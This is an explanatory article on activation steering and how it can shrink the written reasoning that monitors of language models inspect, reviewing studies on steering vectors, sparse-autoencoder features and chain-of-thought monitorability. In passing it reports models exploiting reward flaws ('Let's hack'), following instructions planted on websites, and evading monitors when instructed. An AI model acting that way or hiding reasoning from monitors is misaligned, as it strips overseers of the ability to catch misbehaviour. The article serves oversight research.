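# What oversight is lost when activation steering replaces written reasoning

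## Written reasoning, monitors and activation steering

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it. Researchers first used it to adjust traits such as flattery or readiness to refuse. More recently, they have used it to raise accuracy on problems that otherwise call for written reasoning (also known as chain of thought), the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Those steps help the model reach the answer, and developers also check them, mostly with automated tools, to catch misbehavior. A technique that achieves the same accuracy with less written reasoning therefore leaves developers less text to check.

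Suppose a word problem asks how many bags a baker fills if she bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 45 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. A model told to give only the answer might write "9". If told to think step by step, it might restate the facts, multiply 6 by 12 to get 72, subtract 45 to get 27, divide by 3 and conclude that the baker fills 9 bags. If steering is switched on while the prompt still asks for only the answer, it might write "Let's see, 72 − 45 = 27, and 27 / 3 = 9."

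Suppose the model wrongly answers 24. An overseer who has the full working can see that the model forgot the sale and divided 72 by 3. An overseer who has only the answer can at most tell that it is wrong, and only if someone has already solved the problem. The short steered trace would also show the forgotten sale, but it omits the multiplication of 6 by 12, so the overseer cannot check how the model got 72.

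The baker example is invented, but He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on a standard set of grade-school word problems in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, produced an average of 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) when asked for the answer directly, 234 when asked to reason step by step, and 83 when steered. The steered model still wrote out its working, though more briefly than when asked to reason step by step, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost with the direct prompt.

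### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total, called the residual stream, is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Layers pass information to one another only through this stream. One component of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. The vectors the model computes at each layer and token position are its activations.

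After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

That loop is why written steps can contribute to the model's computation. Inside the model, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. If a subtotal forms at layer 60, the layers above can use it at this position and at later ones, but layer 5 cannot. Once the model has written "72", the number returns as an input token that every layer can use. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

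### Adding a vector

Steering intervenes in the running total. At a chosen layer and token position, the software replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v is a direction with as many entries as h, and α is a number that sets the strength of the push. Steering doesn't change the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. If h were (1, 2), v were (0.5, −1) and α were 2, the later layers would receive (2, 0); real activations have thousands of entries. Layers add to the residual stream and seldom erase from it, so the push reaches later layers unless one of them cancels it. Its effect on the text is harder to predict. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect depends on h and on everything the remaining layers compute, so the same vector may act strongly on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

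The usual way to find v is by contrast. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes a single pair of prompts, one expressing love, say, and the other hate, and subtracts the "hate" activations from the "love" activations. A single pair is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one letter for the behaviour they wanted to isolate and one for its opposite. They recorded the activation at the letter, a(question, letter), and computed

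v = mean over all questions of [a(question, letter for the behaviour) − a(question, letter for its opposite)]

Subtracting one version's activations from the other's cancels out whatever the two share. In one demonstration, Llama 2 was asked about eating nothing but dessert at every meal. With the flattery vector added at a strength of 2, the model called this a great idea, and at −2 it declined to recommend the diet. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse, which limits how large the steering strength, α, can be in practice.

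To build a reasoning vector, He et al. gave the model the same problems under two prompts, one asking for the answer without explanation and one asking for step-by-step work. They then subtracted the average activation at the end of the direct prompt from the average at the end of the step-by-step prompt. The resulting vector is imprecise because it also captures any other difference between the prompts, including formatting and wordiness, and it had almost no effect on one of the three models they tried.

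They did better with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks activations into components. Its encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of h from that list. Training favours accurate rebuilding from few nonzero entries, so each entry tends to represent a pattern that recurs in the activations. Such an entry is called an SAE feature, and the decoder assigns it its own direction. To steer with a feature, one raises its entry, decodes, and adds the resulting change in the decoder's output to h. If no other entry changes, this adds a multiple of the feature's direction, so the formula is again h + αv, but with a v that includes less unrelated content.

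One experiment on Llama-3.1-8B steered a single feature at one layer, and only for the first token of the answer. In the example shown, the most likely first tokens were numbers and a dollar sign without steering, and "Let" with it. The model then took "Let" as input and wrote out a worked solution, which an overseer could read. In most of the best-known steering results on reasoning tasks, steering likewise triggers or shortens written reasoning and seldom eliminates it. How much an overseer loses should therefore be measured case by case.

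Researchers also read activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns from activations to predict a property such as whether a statement is true. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes in its survey of methods that a single direction can be used for both reading and steering. Researchers can project an activation onto the direction to read the property, or add the direction to the activation to steer the model.

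A high probe score does not by itself show that a model uses the information the probe detects. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as it reprocessed its own reasoning about security flaws in code. The probes could tell well whether the reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. Classifiers that had only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been detecting what the model had just read rather than anything it had worked out. The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the activations while the model generated new answers. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is limited evidence that the model uses the direction.

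### Monitors, monitorability and faithfulness

A monitor is a person, model or classifier that inspects a run for a specified behaviour. The monitor is now typically a second language model that reviews the first one's actions and reasoning text, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When it flags something, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further. Some monitors receive the activations, some the raw written reasoning, and some only a provider's summary or the explanation shown to users. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking a monitor needs to judge how confident the model was.

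Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from what it is allowed to see, so it depends on the monitor and the behaviour as well as the model. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, and it does not depend on a monitor.

Written reasoning can give a false account of how a model reached its answer and still contain the information a monitor needs. The evaluation group METR gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue that gave away the answer, and looked for signs of the clue in the written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) illustrates the idea with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model struggles with the problem, then writes that in a dream it saw it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2, which is 16. It goes back to the problem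 for a while, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The model invented the dream, but a reader can still see that it didn't solve the problem, and a monitor can detect that it used the clue. In the actual experiments, an automated detector caught clue use about 99 percent of the time, even with clues so simple that the model had no need to write anything about them.

Monitors can also miss errors in reasoning they can read in full. Li and colleagues showed a jury of three language models the code, the DeepSeek model's reasoning, its answer and the reference answer. In one case the model had written that stray null characters would lead a program to reserve too little memory, and the jury passed the analysis as correct. The reserved space is enough, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A more faithful trace would not have helped, because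 the mistake was already written in the reasoning and the jury did not recognise it.

### The case for reading written reasoning, and its limits

The standard argument for this kind of monitoring comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Its main reason for optimism is that some tasks need written reasoning. For a sufficiently hard problem, a transformer (the architecture described above) has to use its text as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The architecture makes this working memory necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that people can read it. They can read it because models learn from human text and go on using words much as people do, but a model could still give its tokens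 private meanings.

To draw a conclusion about safety from this, we must also assume that the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. A sophisticated cyberattack, or a model copying its own weights out of a laboratory unnoticed, would seem to require planning, which would then have to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the worst risks but leave open whether it holds in general.

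"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" also observes that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. Models exploiting a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack", and models hijacked by instructions planted on a website have written that they were sending money because the website told them to. Monitors can catch this only for as long as the habit lasts. Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their habit of doing so. The difference matters for steering because a vector might strengthen or weaken the habit, but one that leaves the architecture unchanged should not remove a need that comes from the architecture. Some tasks are said to require written reasoning because the model scored badly without it, and steering may show that the model could have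 done better on them without written steps.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is an incomplete record. Even on a hard task, the written part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations, so a clean trace is weak evidence that a model is well behaved. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor written reasoning is fragile. Training that rewards only final results may let the text drift away from readable English, and training that grades the text for brevity or style may detach it from whatever produces the answer. New architectures may do long reasoning internally and write none of it. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring as an addition to other safety work, never as a replacement for it.

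Later experiments have weakened the argument from need. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on a medical diagnosis task, keeping only cases where the model had almost no chance of reaching the diagnosis without written steps. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned it. In their hypothetical explanation, a model may need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units but can factor in the patient's age in a single pass through the layers, so a monitor reading the text could miss the influence of age.

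Developers now report some of the decline that Korbak and colleagues feared. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, though the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed it to evade monitors. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) records similar concerns from Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their newest models. Two months after the Astra release, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises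 developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026) to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, other things being equal, until methods for reading a model's internals offer similar insight.

That advice is about how developers build models, but steering needs no new architecture or further training. Anyone who can reach the activations can add a vector at run time, even if someone else measured the model's monitorability without steering. The missing steps hardly matter in the baker example, because an overseer who sees only "9" can redo the sum. But redoing a diagnosis or a security review may take as much work as the model saved. What can an overseer no longer check if a vector supplies the accuracy that written steps used to supply?

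## How steering one internal feature raises accuracy without a reasoning prompt

He and colleagues got most of the benefit of a reasoning prompt on grade-school word problems without using one. In the two Llama models, steering a single SAE feature for one token was enough. The token counts suggest that the steering mostly makes the model start writing out its working, although the jump in accuracy alone looks like unwritten reasoning, as the paper's first title implied.

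The word problems come from GSM8K, a benchmark whose questions take several steps of arithmetic. He and colleagues also used logic puzzles about the order of three objects, from the BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collection, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

### Finding the feature and pushing it

To find candidate features, He and colleagues took 1,000 GSM8K training problems and gave the model each one under the direct prompt and again under a reasoning prompt, which asked it to analyse the information, deduce intermediate conclusions and then finalise an answer. At a chosen layer, they recorded the SAE's list of feature values, z. For every feature i they computed

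dᵢ = mean of zᵢ under the reasoning prompt − mean of zᵢ under the direct prompt

and ranked the features by dᵢ. A feature near the top is more active when the prompt asks for reasoning. That is only a correlation, so the real test is to push the feature and see what the model does.

The push happens only at the position that produces the first token of the answer. The software raises the chosen entry to z′ᵢ = zᵢ + p, where the steering strength α sets the size of p, and adds the resulting change in the decoder's output to h:

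h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

The subtraction matters because an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly. Suppose h is (10, 4), and the decoder returns (9, 5) from the original list and (9, 8) after the push. The difference is (0, 3), so h′ is (10, 7). If the software had replaced h with the decoder's output, the model would have received (9, 8), and the first entry would have changed from 10 to 9 only because of the SAE's rebuilding error. That error could then have changed the model's behaviour, a possibility that adding only the difference rules out.

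The headline result, which used a single feature, comes from the Llama models. He and colleagues steered feature 8629 at layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter model and feature 13709 at layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter model. The feature numbers are only positions in the SAE's list. In other models they steered several features at once, five in Alibaba's Qwen3 models and ten in Google's Gemma-3 models.

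The two prompts also differ in more than the request for steps. In the Llama version, the reasoning prompt gives the model the role of a logical reasoning assistant and specifies a closing phrase for the answer. A feature could therefore rank highly because it tracks the role or the closing phrase. A control experiment reduces this concern. When He and colleagues steered randomly chosen active features from the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 26.1 percent over ten runs, barely above the unsteered model's 24.5 percent. Steering feature 8629 gave 73.3 percent, so an arbitrary change to the activations doesn't have the same effect, whatever this feature represents.

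### How much accuracy returns, and how much text

Each cell in the middle three columns gives accuracy on GSM8K and average response length. The share of the accuracy gap recovered is (steered − direct) / (reasoning prompt − direct). The share of text kept is the number of tokens the model writes when steered divided by the number it writes under the reasoning prompt.

| Model | Direct prompt | Steered direct | Reasoning prompt | Gap recovered | Text kept |
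|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5%, 17 tokens | 73.3%, 83 tokens | 79.3%, 234 tokens | 89% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7%, 12 tokens | 88.8%, 53 tokens | 96.1%, 268 tokens | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5%, 32 tokens | 60.0%, 141 tokens | 61.1%, 421 tokens | 96% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.8%, 66 tokens | 74.8%, 651 tokens | 77.4%, 694 tokens | 94% | 94% |

The last model is a Llama that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. Steering recovers nearly all of its accuracy and removes almost none of its text. Gemma-3-4B goes further in the same direction. Steering raised its accuracy from 8.4 to 74.0 percent and its average response from 6 tokens to 243, which is longer than what it writes under the reasoning prompt. (The 8.4 percent may understate what Gemma can do directly. Its direct prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, ends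 with an end-of-text marker that the printed reasoning prompt lacks.)

On the same benchmark, the same technique removes four fifths of the written reasoning from one model and adds to it in another. The gap recovered hardly varies across the four models in the table, so an overseer can't use it to tell how much text is left to read.

The share of the accuracy gap that steering recovers makes the steered models look more reliable than they are. Llama-3.3-70B recovers 85 percent of the gap, but it gets 11.2 percent of the problems wrong when steered and 3.9 percent wrong under the reasoning prompt, so its error rate nearly triples. The smaller Llama's error rate rises less, from 20.7 to 26.7 percent. Each wrong answer from the steered 70B model also comes with only about a fifth of the usual working, which leaves less for anyone trying to find the mistake.

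Why does the R1-distilled model keep its text when the ordinary Llamas lose so much? One possibility is that steering acts as an on/off switch that sometimes fails. Suppose it turned on ordinary reasoning for 94 percent of the problems and left the rest as direct answers. That would produce the R1-distilled model's accuracy on GSM8K, and the average response would be

0.94 × 694 + 0.06 × 66 ≈ 656 tokens

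which is very near the 651 that He and colleagues measured. The same sum for Llama-3.3-70B predicts about 230 tokens, and the steered model wrote 53. The 70B model must therefore be reasoning in a shorter style, whatever share of the problems the switch catches. The R1-distilled model isn't a perfect switch either: on the logic puzzles it recovered 96 percent of the gap with 294 tokens in place of 495.

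The shorter style may come from the direct prompt rather than the feature. The steered model still sees the prompt's instruction to give no explanations, so if it begins to write a solution anyway, it might well keep it terse. DeepSeek trained the distilled model on long reasoning, so that model may have a stronger tendency to write at length once it starts.

A terse solution can still be useful to a reader. Several short equations and an answer fit in 53 tokens, which is perhaps enough to recompute a grade-school problem, but there is little room to explain why the model chose those equations. In the baker example, a reader might see the subtraction but not learn whether the model took the 45 rolls to be sold or burnt. Response lengths also vary widely. Steered responses from Llama-3.1-8B average 83 tokens with a standard deviation of 53, so some must contain far less working than the average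 suggests.

### Why the push works as a trigger

The shift in the most likely first token, from a number to "Let", largely explains these results. Once the model has written "16", it has in effect given its answer and only has to stop, whereas "Let" usually leads into a worked solution, which the model can finish without further steering.

Steering could also raise accuracy in a less visible way. The altered activation at that first position stays in the model's memory of the conversation, and attention components in later layers can use it when generating every subsequent token. To separate this effect from that of the first word, one could start an unsteered model's answer with "Let" and leave it to finish. If it did as well as the steered model, the visible word would account for the whole effect.

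Steering triggered a coherent multi-step written solution from Qwen, even though the direct prompt explicitly forbade reasoning and intermediate steps. The prompt also contained a control marker that is supposed to switch off written thinking.

The timing experiments also fit this account. He and colleagues moved the one-token push to later and later positions in the answer. With a single feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first position, and accuracy soon approached that of the unsteered model. A direct answer may be over in three tokens, so a push at the fourth comes too late to change it. When they pushed the ten top-ranked features together, the benefit faded more gradually with delay and the responses were longer. This led them to suggest that one feature can start the reasoning but several sustain it.

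On 200 GSM8K problems, He and colleagues recorded the feature's highest value in the first 20 tokens of each answer. Under the reasoning prompt, it averaged 0.10 for correct answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, a difference well within chance. If the feature measured how well the model was reasoning, it should have been higher for correct answers. He and colleagues conclude that the feature marks entry into a "reasoning mode" and indicates little about what happens there. This would also explain why steering adds almost nothing when the model is already prompted to reason, since it has already entered the mode.

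Even as a marker of the reasoning mode, the feature is weaker than the reported strong association implies. It averaged 0.10 under the reasoning prompt and 0.01 under the direct one, and its correlation with the type of prompt was 0.14, so the type of prompt accounts for about 2 percent of its variation. The standard deviation under the reasoning prompt was 0.41, four times the mean. Because the feature can't go below zero, a spread that large means it was close to zero in most runs. Increasing feature 8629 is enough to make Llama start reasoning, but the model usually starts with little help from it and seems to have other ways of doing so.

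How much the SAE helps depends on the model. He et al. compared its features with a simpler steering vector made from average differences, also added only at the first token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector did nearly as well as the feature, with 68.4 percent accuracy on GSM8K and 88 tokens of text. On Gemma-3-4B it reached 16.2 percent, against 74.0 for the features, and on Qwen3-4B it barely changed accuracy, from 34.5 to 34.6 percent. The comparison is narrow because it tests the vector only at the first token, while other steering methods act throughout the answer. Response length is the more useful pattern for an overseer, since Qwen's average response stayed at 32 tokens when the vector failed and grew to 141 when the features succeeded.

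### Whether the feature represents reasoning

He and colleagues argue that their feature is linked to reasoning itself and isn't merely a response to certain words. Prompts that told the model to think carefully, solve the problem carefully or explain how it got the answer all activated the feature, some more strongly than the original reasoning prompt. A "pseudo" prompt, which asked the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but to do no calculation, activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did.

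These tests rule out the simplest alternative, that the feature activates at any mention of steps, but it could still mean something like "a worked solution starts here". Such a feature would also stay inactive on the pseudo prompt, which tells the model not to work anything out.

There are general grounds for suspecting features of this kind. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that an SAE tends to pick out the verbal habits that accompany reasoning and to lose the reasoning. Their simplified model splits an activation into two parts:

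h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random mixture of many other directions that represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. The SAE incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of feature activity. In this setting, the best code shrinks every entry by λ/2 and sets any entry smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose the cue and the varied part are equally strong (a = b = 1), the varied part is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue's entry shrinks from 1 to 0.8. A typical entry in the varied part is about 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so it becomes 0. Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much of the varied part remains on average, measured as the sum of its squared entries. The limit is about 5 percent here, and it falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They offer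 the model as motivation for their experiments, since real SAE training is messier.

Ma and colleagues collected features that were more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text, taking the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination. For 248 of the features that didn't respond, they had another language model write text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 held up as a feature specific to reasoning. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down", which is uncomfortably close to what Llama writes when He and colleagues steer feature 8629.

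This test may be too severe. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably fail, just as one that tracked a catchphrase would. Ma and colleagues also chose their features by comparing texts, while He and colleagues compared prompts, so the two sets of features may not overlap. Finally, Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread across many features, with no single feature representing it.

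Ma and colleagues got different results from He and colleagues in a small test that steered three features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9 percent to 33.3, 20.2 or 13.6 percent, depending on the feature. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it stayed level for one feature and fell for the other two. But the unsteered model scored 26.7 percent on AIME, which is too high for guessing because the answers are whole numbers up to 999. The model was presumably writing out its reasoning already, so a feature that triggers reasoning would have had nothing to add.

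Results from He and colleagues suggest that the steered feature falls somewhere between a universal reasoning feature and a quirk of one benchmark. They repeated the search separately on GSM8K, GPQA and the logic puzzles and compared the top 25 features from each. GSM8K shared about five with GPQA and about four with the puzzles, while GPQA and the puzzles shared about eleven. The feature they found using GPQA improved accuracy on the other two benchmarks, but not on GPQA itself.

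### The missing gains on GPQA

He and colleagues attribute that last result to GPQA not depending much on multi-step reasoning. Reasoning prompts didn't reliably help there, so steering a feature that triggers reasoning could add little. If they are right, someone overseeing a model that answers graduate-level science questions would lose little when the written steps disappear.

The response lengths suggest another explanation. Under the reasoning prompt, Qwen3-4B averaged 510 tokens on GPQA and scored 18.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The average would be about 510 if the software cut responses off at 512 tokens, a common setting, and nearly every response reached that limit. If a typical finished response took 400 tokens, fewer than one in fifty could have finished. The model would then have scored badly because most responses were cut off before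 stating an answer, and the scorer presumably picked up stray letters from the unfinished text.

Two other results also suggest that the token limit lowered scores under the reasoning prompt. The R1-distilled model clearly had more room, averaging 3,573 tokens on GPQA under that prompt, and the prompt raised its accuracy to 42.9 percent, from 34.3 percent for direct answers. Steering brought accuracy to 41.4 percent with slightly longer responses, which averaged 3,742 tokens. Gemma-3-12B scored 24.4 percent on GPQA with He and colleagues' reasoning prompt, compared with the unsteered score of 37.9 percent that Ma and colleagues report above. The two teams used different prompts and settings, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the limit's effect. Still, 24.4 percent is about chance, and the model can answer some of these questions, so the low score more likely reflects a fault in the test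 than anything about the questions.

A limit of this size would affect the GSM8K figures unevenly. Under the reasoning prompt, the Llama models averaged 234 and 268 tokens, well below the limit. Qwen3-4B averaged 421, so many of its responses may have been cut off, and its score of 61.1 percent is surprisingly low given that Llama-3.1-8B scores 79.3 percent on the same problems. If Qwen3-4B would have scored higher without the limit, steering recovered less than the 96 percent of the gap shown in the table. The Llama rows are therefore more reliable than the Qwen row.

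### Long text after suppression

He and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave Qwen3-4B the reasoning prompt and suppressed the top 25 features by subtracting a scaled version of their contribution from the activations at every step of processing the prompt and generating the response. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, while the average response length rose from 421 to 479 tokens.

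The suppressed model wrote as much as ever, but its answers were wrong seven times out of eight, so the length of a response is not a reliable sign of careful thought. A monitor that checked only whether the model had shown its working, or counted tokens to estimate effort, would not have detected the problem. A monitor that checked the steps might have done better, depending on whether the text contained visible mistakes or simply wandered, which the averages don't show.

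The possible output limit complicates the result. If the software stopped at 512 tokens, an average of 479 means that many of the suppressed responses were at or near the limit, and the 12.1 percent figure may partly reflect solutions that were cut off before reaching an answer. In that case, suppression made the model ramble, which is a different failure from reasoning badly. The logic puzzles give cleaner evidence. Suppression shortened those responses from an average of 458 tokens to 401, and accuracy still fell from 98.8 to 62.8 percent, so the limit is a less likely cause. On GPQA, accuracy rose slightly, from 18.8 to 21.7 percent, as the average length fell to 476 tokens. He and colleagues take this as more evidence that reasoning doesn't help on GPQA, but the same result would appear if shorter responses let the model finish a few more answers within the limit.

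The collapse also doesn't prove that these 25 features carry the reasoning, because subtracting any 25 active features at every token might damage a model's arithmetic. The random-feature control described earlier can't rule this out, since it used a different model and steered only at the first token. It is safer to conclude that a model can keep producing pages of apparent working after losing whatever made that working useful.

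### Getting short reasoning by asking for it

If steering let Llama-3.3-70B do part of its reasoning without writing it, the steered model should need less text than one simply told to be brief. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested 31 prompts for shortening written reasoning, such as word limits, bullet points only, or no proper grammar. When told to use only numbers or equations, the same 70B model scored 89.6 percent on 500 GSM8K problems with an average of 81 tokens. The steered model scored 88.8 percent with 53. Steering therefore uses about a third fewer tokens at roughly equal accuracy, which is useful but much less than its fivefold saving over a full reasoning prompt.

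Lee and colleagues also found that the length of a model's response affects its accuracy far more than the style does. Most problems had a minimum length, and in any style, responses above it were nearly always right and responses below it nearly always wrong. For Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, this rule correctly separated right answers from wrong ones 96 percent of the time. They used the minimum lengths to estimate that the model could reach its best accuracy with an average of 27 tokens if it used exactly the right number on each problem, which a practical prompt is unlikely to achieve. The steered model used 53 tokens, about twice the estimate, so its accuracy isn't evidence that it moved any reasoning out of the text. It may only have left out words it didn't need.

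GSM8K is an easy benchmark for this purpose, and writing less reduces accuracy more on harder problems. On university-level mathematics questions, the numbers-only prompt cut the 70B model's accuracy from 74.4 to 63.4 percent. There is no reason to expect a steered model to stay as accurate with so little text on harder problems.

He and colleagues seem to have moved towards the same view. They first called their paper *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought: A Latent Computational Mode in Large Language Models*, and Ma and colleagues cite it under that title. The later title refers to triggering chain of thought, which is a better description because whenever steering produced a large gain on GSM8K, the model also wrote considerably more than it did when answering directly.

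A steered model that became more accurate without writing anything extra would support the earlier title. The comparison with the cruder steering vector includes one small, possible example. On the logic puzzles, adding that vector to Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy from 50.8 to 56.0 percent, a net gain of 13 answers on 250 puzzles, while every response stayed at three tokens, too few for any written reasoning. The gain could be chance if the vector flipped several dozen answers in both directions, or the vector could have nudged the model towards an option that happened to be correct more often. If the gain is real, an overseer would have no written reasoning to check.

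## Steering methods that leave less written reasoning, or none

Most steering methods other than He and colleagues' improve a written solution or shorten a long one. The few that produce an answer without written reasoning are either used on tasks that need little reasoning or evaluated on something other than whether the model solves the problem.

### Methods that keep the text

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked what a thinking model, one trained to reason at length before answering, gains over its base model. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the thinking model processes the same text. At every position, the software compares the two models' predictions for the next token. If they match, it writes that token. If they differ, a small SAE assigns the thinking model's activation to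 one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. The software then adds the steering vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations, and the base model produces the token. They had trained each vector to make the base model favour the thinking model's token wherever the two models disagreed.

Four of the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct solutions. For these, the hybrid recovered an average of about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between base and thinking model across three sets of maths problems, while steering only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's written reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent. That figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training; the four purely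 distilled models average about 8 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. They add that better-trained vectors might recover more of the distilled models' gap.

The vectors don't encode when to apply them, so the hybrid must also run the thinking model at every token. In tests on two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to between 20 and 28 percent. Steering at random positions cut it to 28 percent for the 32-billion-parameter pair and to below zero for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair. Because the hybrid runs both models, it saves no computation, and it usually gets worse answers than the thinking model alone.

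An overseer loses no text either. The hybrid writes ordinary solutions of up to 2,048 tokens. On one problem about the coefficients of a quadratic, the base model settles on a wrong answer, while the hybrid makes an estimate, judges it too low and tries specific values until it finds the right one. The software could also log which kind of step triggered each steering intervention, which an unsteered model doesn't provide.

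In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find steering vectors. They froze the model's weights, started from a vector of zeros and had the model write 16 solutions to each problem. Training then adjusted the vector to make solutions with correct answers more likely. The group had found earlier that training a separate vector at each layer can match the gain from full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights. In the newer experiments, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a vector at a single layer recovered part of that gain.

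A vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret because no later layer can process it, so it can only change which token comes next. In Qwen, it closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, and its largest effect was to make the answer begin with "To". When Sinii et al. replaced the vector with "To" at the end of the prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. The feature from He et al. still needs the same test. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, likewise found that steering a single reasoning feature works much like adding a guiding token to the prompt.

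One layer earlier, the Qwen vector also promotes words that continue the written reasoning, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". The reward depends on correct answers, so training does not push the model to write less. The vectors also transfer between related models. Those trained on the Llama base model gave its chat-tuned version 74 percent of the gain that version gets from vectors trained on it directly. A developer could therefore steer a model with vectors that nobody had trained or tested on it.

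### Methods that shorten the text

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) aimed to shorten the long solutions of thinking models. For each of 50 problems, they collected a wordy solution from the model and a terse, mostly symbolic one from GPT-4o. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the wordy solution's final activation from the terse one's and averaging the differences across problems. They add this vector at one layer for every token the model generates.

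The table compares this with prompting the model to keep each step to about five words. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, harder than GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count.

| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | Prompted to be brief | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6%, 1,080 | 87.9%, 550 | 88.6%, 536 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8%, 3,984 | 88.2%, 1,852 | 89.0%, 1,543 |
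| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 89.1%, 2,610 | 89.1%, 914 | 89.3%, 850 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 89.2%, 3,554 | 88.8%, 3,028 | 89.2%, 2,353 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5%, 1,530 | 96.2%, 1,116 | 96.4%, 830 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8%, 4,508 | 93.8%, 3,400 | 94.2%, 2,222 |

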